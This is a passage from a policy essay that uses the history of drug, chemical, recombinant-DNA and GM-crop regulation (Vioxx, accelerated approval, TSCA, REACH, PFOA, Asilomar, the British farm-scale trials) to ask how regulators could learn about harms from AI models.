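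Even so, most of the harm that Peltzman and Wardell described came from patients going without treatment rather than from lost knowledge about risk. In the RAND scenarios for self-driving cars, too, the harm from delay was mainly lost benefits. The drug lag was also temporary. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and by the 2000s the agency usually finished its reviews before its European counterpart. American patients are now often the first to take a new drug, so other countries learn from their experience.

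### What trials miss

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. By early 2017, 71 of them (32%) had prompted at least one new safety measure. There were three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and 59 safety announcements. The first measure for a drug typically came 4.2 years after approval. About a third of the drugs therefore had important risks that were not discovered before approval, but very few were dangerous enough to be withdrawn.

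How much harm is found also depends on how hard people look for it. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues studied 52 cancer drugs in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026). For 13 of the drugs, the FDA said that the required confirmation studies must include safety analyses. It later took safety action on 12 of those 13, compared with 24 of the other 39. Active monitoring may have found more harm, but the FDA may also have asked for safety analyses where it already suspected a problem.

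A duty to monitor is not enough if the studies are badly designed. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* (2026) examined 24 follow-up studies required by Korean rules. None had a comparison group, so they could show how often patients taking the drug fell ill, but not whether similar people who had not taken it fell ill less often.

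The painkiller Vioxx shows how long a common harm can go unrecognised. Merck began selling it in the United States in May 1999, mainly for arthritis. In a trial of about 8,000 patients published in 2000, 0.4% of those on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, and Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. Vioxx stayed on sale until September 2004, when a trial testing whether it prevented bowel growths found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it than among those taking a placebo.

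That second trial involved only 2,586 people. Patients on Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.78 on placebo. A doctor with 100 such patients would have seen one or two cases a year instead of about one, and would have had no reason to blame the drug. About 20 million Americans had taken Vioxx by then. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. A long trial against placebo before approval could have revealed the risk years earlier, so a stricter rule would have sped up learning about this harm.

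The rare blood clots caused by Janssen's Covid-19 vaccine came to light much faster. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 27 February 2021, after a trial with about 44,000 participants, half of whom received it. On 13 April the government recommended a pause because six women had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, along with low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. By then about 6.8 million people had received the vaccine.

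By March 2022, the FDA had confirmed 60 cases of such clotting with low platelets, nine of them fatal. That is about 3.2 cases per million doses, and at that rate a trial with 22,000 vaccinated people has a 7% chance of including even one case. The Janssen trial did include one, but a single case was not enough to show that the vaccine caused it.

The six cases stood out because this combination of clots and low platelets is unusual. Doctors had an established system for reporting suspected vaccine injuries, and European reports about AstraZeneca's similar vaccine had already alerted them. The warning also included advice to avoid heparin, a standard treatment for clots that might have made these patients worse. The pause ended after ten days, with a new warning about the risk. Mass use revealed this harm within weeks, but only because people were looking for it and could recognise it.

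The case does not show that authorising Covid-19 vaccines quickly was a mistake. *Peltzman Revisited*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, finds that their accelerated approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

### Early access in exchange for later evidence

Since 1992, the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease before anyone has shown that it helps patients live longer or feel better. For this accelerated approval, the company only needs evidence of an effect, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict that benefit. It must then run a trial to confirm the benefit while patients are using the drug.

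The results for cancer drugs are mixed. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017 that had more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 43% of them. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) covers 102 confirmatory trials from a longer period. About a third found improved survival, and 14 of the 35 that reported on quality of life found that it improved.

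*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated that early access also added a total of 76,000 years to the lives of about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Three approvals accounted for 68% of that gain. Fewer than half the patients took a drug for a use in which it improved survival, and 17% took one for a use that the company or the FDA later withdrew. Medicare spent an extra $20 billion or so, or $263,000 for each year of life gained.

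The promised evidence has often come late or not at all. Naci and colleagues report that nearly half of the drug uses given accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. Once a drug is on sale, the company has less reason to finish the trial quickly, and patients have less reason to join a trial in which they may not get the drug, since their doctor can prescribe it. In more than half of cases, the later trial measured only another indirect sign of benefit, so even a successful result did not show that patients lived longer.

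Bad results have also taken years to change practice. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A large trial reported in 2019 that it didn't work, but the company fought to keep it on sale, and the FDA did not withdraw approval until April 2023.

Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants the approval. Companies must report on these trials' progress about every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs whose benefits the trials fail to confirm. The power to require an earlier trial start matters most for learning, because patients join the trial while the drug is still hard to get elsewhere.

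*Adaptive Licensing* (2012), by Hans-Georg Eichler of the European Medicines Agency and colleagues, proposed replacing the single decision to approve a drug with a more gradual series of decisions. Regulators would first allow the drug for a limited group of patients, be open about how much was uncertain, and collect data on the people treated. They would then widen, narrow or end access as the evidence developed. The agency tested a version of this idea, called adaptive pathways, from 2014 to 2016.

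Critics thought Eichler's plan promised more learning than regulators could deliver. Courtney Davis and colleagues argued in the BMJ in 2016 that companies often fail to complete the studies they promise, and that data from ordinary care cannot replace randomised trials. They also warned that regulators find it difficult to remove a drug once it is in use. The American experience supports their points about unfinished studies and the difficulty of removing drugs. Eichler's plan would work only if regulators could make companies collect the evidence and were prepared to withdraw access when the results were bad.

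### How far the comparison with AI goes

Medicines and AI systems have similar problems with rare and common harms. A new and unmistakable failure of a chatbot would resemble the vaccine clots, while a small increase in depression among its users would be more like Vioxx. The record of accelerated approval is also relevant to any plan to release an AI model now and study it later. The study should begin before the developer gets permission to release the model, while the authority still has a strong means of making the developer finish the study.

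Unlike an AI model, a drug is a fixed substance. The Vioxx on sale in 2004 was the same chemical patients took in 1999, so researchers could combine five years of evidence. An AI developer may replace a model several times in that period, or change its behaviour overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A three-year trial of one version would help to judge a later version only where the two behaved alike. Approval of the original model could not cover every later change without new tests.

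Drug regulators also know much more about how drugs are used than AI regulators know about how chatbots are used. A prescription identifies the patient, drug and dose, and researchers can link it to hospital records. Someone may use three chatbots under different names, for everything from homework to medical advice, and never mention them to a doctor. The FDA also approves each drug for particular diseases, while a general-purpose model has no such list of uses to test. Doctors can prescribe drugs for other purposes, but the range of uses is still much narrower than for a general-purpose model.

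The hardest difference between medicines and AI is in tracing harm to people who never used the product. Thalidomide injured children who had not taken it, but investigators could trace each case through the mother. If a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the patients' records will not show any connection with the model. A randomised trial that gave the model to half of a group of volunteers would not reveal this harm either, because an attack on the local hospital would affect both halves equally.

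AI is easier to test than medicines in one respect, because a developer can sample a model's replies without any users, while a drug company has to give its product to people to learn how it affects them. An approval process for AI could therefore gather much of its evidence in days or weeks and reserve long trials for effects on users that take time to appear.

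## Chemicals: wide use without a duty to test

American law required drug companies to test their products before selling them, but it required much less of companies that made solvents, flame retardants and plastics. Tens of thousands of these chemicals stayed in use for decades with little testing. If wide use were enough to reveal harm, regulators should have known a great deal about them by the end of the twentieth century.

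### The circle in American law

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976 so that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could obtain data on chemicals and control the dangerous ones. When the EPA began its reviews in 1979, about 62,000 chemicals were already on the market, and the law let them stay there untested. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains why the EPA learned so little about them.

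Before the EPA could order tests on a chemical, it had to find that existing data were insufficient and that tests were necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and substantial amounts reached people or the environment. The best evidence that a chemical is dangerous usually comes from tests, so the agency needed some evidence of risk before it could order the tests that would provide more. Showing wide exposure was also difficult, because the EPA had to estimate how many people came into contact with the chemical, by what route, and how much they took in. A single rule requiring tests took two to ten years.

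By 2005 the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had reviewed about 2% of them internally. It had banned or limited only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. In 1998 it looked for public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported at more than a million pounds a year. About 7% of them had all six kinds of information needed for a basic assessment, and 43% had none of the six.

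The law also gave companies a reason not to test their chemicals. It did not require them to do so, but they had to tell the EPA immediately if they learned of a substantial risk. Testing a chemical could therefore oblige a company to report a risk it would otherwise not have known about.

Ordinary use could not make up for the missing tests. Few people know which flame retardant is in their sofa, whereas patients know which drug they take. When nearly everyone has some contact with a chemical, researchers have no obvious comparison group.

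Even strong evidence did not always lead to action. The EPA spent ten years on asbestos, reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1989 banned almost all products containing it. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that a milder rule would be inadequate.

In June 2016 Congress allowed the EPA to order tests when it needs data to assess a chemical, without first showing that the chemical may be dangerous. The EPA must now assess existing chemicals in order of priority and by set deadlines, and it must decide whether a new chemical poses an unreasonable risk before anyone can sell it. It no longer has to choose the least burdensome rule. However, an existing chemical can still stay on sale untested while it awaits assessment. The EPA has missed some of the new deadlines, partly because it had not planned for the staff it needed, according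 to Bergeson & Campbell's *GAO Report Finds Workforce Planning Gaps Contributed to EPA’s Missed TSCA Deadlines* (2023).

### No data, no market

In 2006, the European Union put the burden of testing on companies with a regulation called REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals). Anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply safety data, and larger volumes require more tests. The rule is "no data, no market". A company that omits a required test without a valid reason is breaking the law, and ECHA does not have to show that the chemical is dangerous before demanding the test.

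REACH let existing chemicals stay on the market while companies collected the data. It set deadlines in 2010, 2013 and 2018, starting with the highest-volume and most hazardous substances. Exposure therefore continued, and companies produced evidence because they would otherwise lose the right to sell. By the last deadline they had filed nearly 90,000 registrations, according to Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?* These covered about 21,500 substances, since many companies registered the same ones. In 1999, by contrast, the European Chemicals Bureau found a full set of basic data for only 14% of Europe's high-volume chemicals.

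Britain's experience shows how much the deadline for supplying data matters. After leaving the EU's system in 2021, Britain set up its own register, but it has postponed the date by which companies must supply full data for chemicals already registered in the EU. *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*, from the British regulator HSE, reports that most of the files submitted by the end of 2025 contained little data. Much of the missing information is already in the European files, so British companies are mostly withholding existing data.

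The European files have serious faults too. Springer, Herrmann and colleagues (2015), in *REACH Compliance*, screened 1,814 files on chemicals with volumes of at least 1,000 tonnes a year for the German government. They found that 58% fell short of the requirements, could not reach a conclusion on 42%, and passed only one file.

That result sounds worse than it is, because a file had to pass on all eight subjects the team checked, from genetic damage to harm to aquatic life. Most of the failed files fell short on only one or two. In a later German study of smaller-volume chemicals, an average of 45% of the entries on each subject passed and 24% failed, according to the Food Packaging Forum, a research foundation. If each file had an independent 45% chance of passing on each of eight subjects, only about 3 files in 1,814 would pass on all of them.

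Some companies had tested a material that did not match the chemical they registered, and others had not followed the official test methods. In the undecided files, companies had often borrowed data from a similar chemical or argued that a test was unnecessary. Either may be legitimate, but an expert has to check the reasoning. In 2017, ECHA checked 222 files, mostly on chemicals it already had reason to worry about, and asked for more information in 151 cases. Since 2008, its checks had most often found gaps in the data on birth defects, genetic damage, fertility and long-term harm to aquatic life. These harms are slow or hidden, so ordinary use often fails to reveal them too.

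The files have improved since then, but SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) reports that poor data and late updates still hinder ECHA's work. Even so, REACH has produced evidence that had not emerged from decades of sales. This evidence shows that companies had left a great deal of useful testing undone while their products were in wide use. Most of it comes from laboratories, so it does not show that testing can find every harm.

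### PFAS and the evidence in a company's files

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are a group of thousands of synthetic chemicals, many of which repel water and grease. They or the substances they turn into can persist in the environment for a very long time. From 1951, DuPont used one PFAS chemical, PFOA, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By the early 1960s, its scientists knew that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats. The company found PFOA in the umbilical cord blood of a worker's baby in 1981 and in local tap water in 1984.

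TSCA required companies to report substantial risks, but the EPA learned of these findings only after a lawyer for local residents obtained DuPont's internal documents and sent them to the agency. The EPA took legal action in 2004, and the next year DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million without admitting liability.

The residents' lawsuit also produced much better evidence about health. Under the settlement, DuPont paid for research directed by three epidemiologists both sides had accepted. About 69,000 people gave health histories, and most gave blood samples. Some had taken in far more PFOA than others, so the researchers could compare health at different levels of exposure. By 2012 the epidemiologists had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

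By then people had been drinking PFOA for decades. Wide use had made a good study possible, but nobody carried one out until a court case forced the company to fund it. Premise 2 failed here because the company's findings did not reach the people who could act on them.

### CFCs and a warning from theory

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were popular in refrigerators and spray cans because they do not burn and are not very poisonous. An ordinary safety test would have found little wrong with them, and no customer could have noticed the harm they did.

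In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, predicted that escaped CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could then destroy thousands of ozone molecules, which protect life on the ground from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had clearly observed the damage.

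In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. They could see the change because the station had measured ozone since the 1950s. NASA's satellites had also recorded low values, but the agency's software had flagged them as possible errors.

The theory had predicted a gradual worldwide loss of ozone, so the hole over Antarctica was a surprise. Observation therefore still mattered, and it helped persuade governments to agree on worldwide limits in 1987. But if the United States had waited for that observation before restricting anything, it would have released more of a gas that stays in the air for decades. The early ban did not stop scientists from measuring ozone.

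### Costs, substitutes and lost knowledge

Critics of REACH have a good case on cost. The European Commission expected the regulation to cost the chemical industry €2.3 billion over 11 years. In 2009 the toxicologists Thomas Hartung and Costanza Rovida estimated that testing would cost €9.5 billion and use 54 million laboratory animals. Companies have used far fewer animals, partly by borrowing data from similar chemicals. This borrowing is also why so many files are hard to judge.

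Requiring tests can also keep useful products off the market. GAO found that American companies had withdrawn more than 1,600 of 32,000 proposed new chemicals, sometimes after the EPA asked for tests that might have cost more than the chemicals would earn. Some of the withdrawn chemicals may have been safer than the older ones they would have replaced, which companies could keep selling without testing.

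Restricting one chemical can lead companies to use another that is no better. When customers turned against bisphenol A, a plastics ingredient that can mimic the hormone oestrogen, many manufacturers switched to bisphenol S, which has similar effects in laboratory tests. A ban that causes such a switch can also slow learning, because researchers who have studied the old chemical for decades have to start again with its replacement. Requiring data on the replacement too, as REACH does for anything above a tonne a year, reduces this loss of knowledge.

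A narrower rule can sometimes avoid the switch. In the 1970s American officials worried that nitrites in cured meat could form cancer-causing compounds, but nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal food poisoning. In 1978 the government lowered the nitrite limit for bacon and required an ingredient that blocks the reaction. Nearly all bacon had no confirmable levels of the compounds within a year after monitoring began.

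### Counting false alarms

Precaution does little for safety if it often targets harmless products. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) argues that it rarely does. Most of the report describes cases in which governments ignored warnings, including those about leaded petrol, second-hand smoke and mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan. Its editors chose the topics with advice from a board of scientists and asked people with extensive experience of each case to write about it. These histories explain well how businesses and officials delayed action. But the editors deliberately picked mostly cases where the warning proved right, so the collection cannot show how often warnings are right in general.

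Hansen and Tickner looked for the opposite mistake in their chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, including some from industry and think tanks, for cases that somebody had called needless regulation. To count as a false alarm, a case had to involve real government action and at least "high confidence" among scientists that the suspected risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 cases qualified.

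| Verdict on the alleged false alarm | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Most of the 88 cases came from a few critics of regulation, so the result seriously undermines those critics' examples, but it does not show what share of all precautionary rules were mistaken. The number of false alarms is also uncertain. It would rise from 4 to 36 if all 32 unsettled cases turned out to involve regulation of harmless products.

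Two of the four false alarms were not restrictions. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided to have extra maize planted because it expected a crop disease to return on a large scale, and in 1976 the government vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The other two were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin and long delays in approving irradiated food.

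Saccharin is a more useful case for the dispute over learning. The FDA proposed banning it in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but Congress kept it on sale with a warning. Researchers could therefore keep studying people who used it, and they discovered that the cancer arose in rats through a process that does not seem to matter in humans. The warning was dropped in 2000. The United States had banned cyclamates, another group of sweeteners, a few years before the saccharin proposal, and Hansen and Tickner still list them as unsettled. Other countries kept using cyclamates, so the American ban cannot fully explain why the question remains open. Still, banning a harmless product can make it harder to discover that the product is harmless, and a count of mistaken bans that requires strong proof of safety will tend to miss such cases.

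### Who would look for harm from AI

An AI developer that must report known harms but need not look for them has the same incentive to avoid looking as a chemical company under the 1976 law. OpenAI had no figures on users' distress in early 2025 because it was not looking for signs of distress. A developer that looks for harms may create evidence for lawsuits against itself, while a competitor that never looks can truthfully say it knows of no problem. Incident-reporting duties for AI will therefore work better if the law also requires every developer above a certain size to measure a specified list of harms. Outsiders could then see which measurements were missing, as ECHA can with a chemical's file.

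Someone independent would also have to check the measurements. A developer that tests a model without the instructions and tools its customers will get closely resembles the companies that tested the wrong material for REACH. For effects on people, the PFOA study suggests a workable arrangement in which the developer pays for the research and hands over the records, but cannot choose the researchers on its own or keep their findings private.

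## Biotechnology: restrictions that were loosened and restrictions that stayed

Premise 5 of the argument against restriction is that evidence changes what developers and regulators do. For years, strong evidence that tobacco and asbestos were harmful did not lead to effective limits. Two biotechnology cases help show whether evidence of safety can get existing limits removed. American scientists began restricting their own recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and most of the limits were gone by the early 1980s. European governments stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops in 1998, and European farmers still grow very few.

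### From a pause to a rulebook

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms, usually so that a bacterium will copy it. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist telephoned to object, and Berg put the experiment off (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during most of the dispute that followed.

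Some evidence about SV40 already existed, because early polio vaccines grown in monkey cells had accidentally contained it. Scientists who met in January 1973 found no sign of unusual cancer rates among several million people who had received those vaccines. This was mildly reassuring about the virus, but it did not show what would happen if gut bacteria carried its DNA.

In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to the DNA of other viruses or to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, reports that everyone complied, including scientists who disagreed with the request.

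The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work with safeguards matched to the suspected danger. They had little new evidence about that danger. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 request, called for an end to the pause, and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. The scientists had mainly used the time to organise, and at the meeting they worked on designs for bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside a laboratory. Fredrickson writes that the answers would eventually have to come from the same experiments they had barred as potentially hazardous.

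NIH turned the Asilomar agreement into guidelines in June 1976 and made following them a condition of funding. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to sealed laboratories with airlocks (P4). They also required weakened bacteria for riskier work and prohibited some experiments.

### The risk experiment that had to wait

The main fear was that if a bacterium carrying the complete DNA of a tumour virus got into an animal, the viral DNA could escape and infect the animal. NIH scientists planned to test this directly with polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and is not known to harm people.

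They first needed to know how infectious the viral DNA was by itself. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice, though between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram was still typically enough to infect them. Animals that swallowed microgram quantities, a thousand or more times as much, did not become infected.

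The team's main results, published in Science in March 1979, showed that putting the viral DNA into bacteria made it much less dangerous, but not harmless in every form. Live bacteria carrying one copy of the DNA infected no mice, whether swallowed or injected. A bacterial virus carrying two copies joined end to end did infect some mice when injected, though far less efficiently than polyoma itself. This difference makes sense because scientists have to cut the ring of viral DNA open to insert it. The cut breaks a single copy, but a double copy still contains one intact sequence that can come loose.

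The containment rules did delay this experiment. Work with DNA from animal tumour viruses required a P4 laboratory, and Time's *Doomsday* reported in spring 1977 that two new ones were almost ready and that such experiments were due to start that summer. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Mack v. Califano* (1978), lawyers for an infant living in Frederick, Maryland, where the work was to take place, sued in May 1977 to stop it. The two sides agreed in July to suspend the case until NIH had finished an environmental impact statement. In February 1978 the judge let the experiment go ahead, noting that an injunction would delay important scientific information.

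That was 20 months after the guidelines appeared. Planning would have taken some of this time anyway, and the last seven months or so were due to the lawsuit rather than the containment rules. The P4 requirement probably accounted for up to a year of the delay. Because this was a mouse virus, doing the work at a lower level of containment might have produced the same information sooner at little risk.

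Testing was no faster in Europe. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), reports that EMBO proposed its own polyoma test in February 1976, partly to reduce the restrictions. After two years of complicated preparation and work, its scientists found that none of their recombinants infected mouse cells as readily as polyoma DNA alone, and most did so much less readily.

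### Evidence and pressure in the relaxation of 1978

NIH released its looser guidelines in December 1978, and they took effect on 2 January 1979, two months before the polyoma results appeared in Science. NIH officials may have seen early results. But American and European virologists had already recommended much lighter containment for most viral DNA at a meeting in Ascot, England, in January 1978, a month before the judge allowed the American experiment to begin. NIH adopted their recommendations with a few changes. The best-known test of the risk therefore came too late to explain why the experts changed their minds.

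In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met molecular biologists at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Much of their knowledge predated the meeting. Two British scientists had presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 posed a low risk of passing plasmids to other gut bacteria. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson regrets that the molecular biologists who wrote the first rules had not consulted more experts on infection. If they had done so in 1975, they might have learned as much as they did from two years of waiting.

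Research also weakened the original fear. In 1977 scientists discovered that many animal genes contain stretches of non-coding DNA, which bacteria cannot remove. A bacterium that picked up a random piece of animal DNA was therefore less likely to make a working animal protein than people had thought.

More than 250 investigations had meanwhile used recombinant DNA with no sign of harm. But by the rule of three, 250 projects without an accident are compatible with an accident rate of up to 1.2% per project. Scientists had also done much of this work under containment, so the results could not show that containment was unnecessary.

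Krimsky, a scholar of science policy who later served on NIH's advisory committee, describes in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) how people took the Falmouth conclusion as a broader assurance of safety than the discussion had supported. Some participants considered it an open question whether K-12, even if it could not cause an epidemic itself, could pass a dangerous plasmid to a hardier strain.

American regulators also faced pressure to loosen the rules. In late 1977 a French commission approved an experiment with adenovirus DNA in a P3 laboratory, while American rules still required the stricter P4. John Tooze of EMBO told an NIH hearing that December that the American rules were too strict, and the New York Times reported that Europeans were already doing studies that Americans could not. Scientists also lobbied Congress against legislation. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics*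 that commercial interests and international competition did more to loosen the rules than the evidence did, since much uncertainty remained.

A column in Grist, an environmental magazine, recounts a more serious charge by Wright about the polyoma test itself. In the transcript of a 1976 NIH meeting, virologists discussed using bacteria likely to thrive in the test animals, which would have made the test harsher, but chose weakened ones. One said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology." The column's claim that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal is an exaggeration, because Science published the mouse infection results and, in September 1979, a paper on tumours in hamsters.

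The test used weakened bacteria, as the guidelines required for such work, so it was a fair check on experiments that the rules allowed. But it could not show that the same DNA would be safe in a vigorous wild strain.

Evidence seems to have justified most of the relaxation for K-12. For viral DNA, the experts relied more on reasoning, and competition with Europe made them more willing to act before the test was done. They were right in that no epidemic germ has come from this research in the decades since. But Fredrickson insists that nobody should judge the Asilomar decisions by what happened later, and the same applies to the decision to relax the restrictions.

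The rules also changed slowly. Fredrickson writes that within six months they clearly needed revision, yet they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. NIH had given itself no procedure for changing them or for granting small exceptions, and a revision then had to pass public hearings and a review by the health secretary's staff. The 1979 version moved the burden of proof to anyone who wanted special precautions. It also included a procedure for further changes. NIH then revised the rules about every three months, so evidence affected them much faster.

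### American planting and the European moratorium

The 1976 guidelines had also barred scientists from deliberately releasing recombinant organisms into the environment. The United States lifted this ban during the 1980s. American farmers began planting GM soybeans on a large scale in 1996, and by 2003 these covered about four-fifths of the country's soybean area. The most popular GM crops tolerate a broad-spectrum herbicide, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill nearly every plant except the crop.

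The European Union (EU), by contrast, approved no new GM crops from October 1998 until 2004, although no law declared a moratorium. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Safety experiments could not have met this condition, because it required legislation. The rules took effect in April 2004, and a month later the European Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for import. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel, ruling on complaints from the United States, Canada and Argentina, found that the EU had unduly delayed approvals.

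### Britain's split fields

Britain used the interval to run one of the largest ecological experiments anywhere. In 1999 the government commissioned the Farm Scale Evaluations to test whether GM herbicide-tolerant crops, and the spraying that goes with them, would harm farmland wildlife. Killing weeds can harm wildlife because insects feed on them, and birds eat the insects and the weeds' seeds. The industry agreed not to grow the crops commercially until the evaluations were finished.

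The first results covered beet, maize and spring oilseed rape. India Environment Portal's *On trial* (2003) reports that Bayer supplied the oilseed rape, maize and fodder beet, and Monsanto the sugar beet. Researchers used about 60 fields for each crop, according to a press release reproduced in GMWatch's *GM crops harmful to wildlife / Farm Scale Evaluations published* (2003). They split each field in two. The farmer grew a conventional variety in the usual way on one half, and the GM variety with its matching herbicide on the other. Both halves had the same farmer, the same weather and, as far as possible, the same soil, so the comparison was fair. Sixty fields per crop gave researchers a good chance of detecting a difference of about 50%.

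The researchers counted weeds, the seeds that weeds dropped, and the seeds left in the soil. They also counted insects, spiders, slugs and other small animals in the crop and at the field's edge. The table gives the main differences, including those for winter oilseed rape, which the researchers published in 2005.

| Crop | Weeds in the GM half | Bees and butterflies in the GM half |
|---|---|---|
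| Beet | Weight and seeds a third to a sixth of the conventional half | Fewer of both |
| Spring oilseed rape | Weight and seeds a third to a sixth of the conventional half | Fewer butterflies |
| Maize | 82% more weight and 87% more seeds | More at some times of year |
| Winter oilseed rape | Fewer broad-leaved weeds, more grasses | Fewer of both |

The soil also held about 20% fewer weed seeds after GM beet and spring rape, so the loss could build up over several seasons. The Scottish Crop Research Institute, which took part, concluded that growing these two crops as the companies recommended would speed up the decline of wildlife on arable land.

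These differences came from the herbicides, not the genes themselves. Farmers sprayed GM beet and rape with herbicides that killed more weeds than their usual ones. In maize, the usual herbicides killed more weeds because most farmers used atrazine or a related chemical. *Responses of plants and invertebrate trophic groups to contrasting herbicide regimes (2003)* found that the numbers of some groups of small animals differed up to tenfold between crops, while the effect of GM management was relatively small. A farmer could therefore affect wildlife more by replacing one conventional crop with another, which required no permission, than by switching to a GM variety.

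Newspapers and magazines drew different conclusions from the same results. Times Higher Education's *Largest ever GM crop trials deliver inconclusive results* (2003) said the trials had not settled whether GM technology was better or worse for the environment. Cookson and Mason (2003), in *GM crop impact trial finds threat to environment*, emphasised the harm. Walgate, in *Mixed results in GM crop trial*, gave the most accurate account of the three, because the results were clear for each crop but did not support a single conclusion about the technology.

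Opponents of GM crops had two substantial objections to the trials. Lim (2003), in *GM Crops Harm Wildlife*, pointed out that they ignored other environmental questions, such as whether the new genes would spread to other plants. According to GMWatch, the Soil Association, which promotes organic farming, told Parliament that the herbicides used in the maize trials had favoured the GM crop. This objection became stronger when the EU decided to phase out atrazine, one of these herbicides, just as the results appeared. The researchers reanalysed their data in 2004 and found that the ban would probably reduce the advantage of GM maize but not remove it.

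### What governments did with the results

The British government used the evidence to decide on each crop separately. DEFRA's *Farm scale evaluation results* (2003) records that the government passed the findings to its statutory advisers. In March 2004 the government opposed growing the GM beet and spring rape and agreed in principle to the maize, if farmers managed it as they had in the trials. Bayer withdrew the maize three weeks later, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. The experiment changed the government's position on each crop, but British farmers planted none of them commercially.

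The trials also had no effect on conventional maize, although its usual herbicides had left less food for wildlife. European law required approval for genetically modified (GM) crops but not for ordinary changes in farming that did as much damage. Regulators could therefore use the evidence to stop a harmful GM crop far more easily than a harmful conventional practice.

Evidence from American use of GM crops kept accumulating. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed about two decades of commercial planting and some 900 studies. It found no substantiated evidence that foods from GM crops were riskier to health than those from conventional crops, and no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused environmental problems. But it found that weeds resistant to the main herbicide had become a major problem for farmers. The British trials could not have discovered this, because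 resistance spreads only after years of repeated spraying.

Europe's restriction unintentionally gave the committee a comparison group. Americans and Canadians had eaten GM foods since the 1990s, while people in Britain and western Europe had eaten few. The committee compared long-term trends in cancer, obesity, diabetes and other conditions in the two regions and found no pattern suggesting that GM foods were a cause. A comparison between whole countries would miss a small effect.

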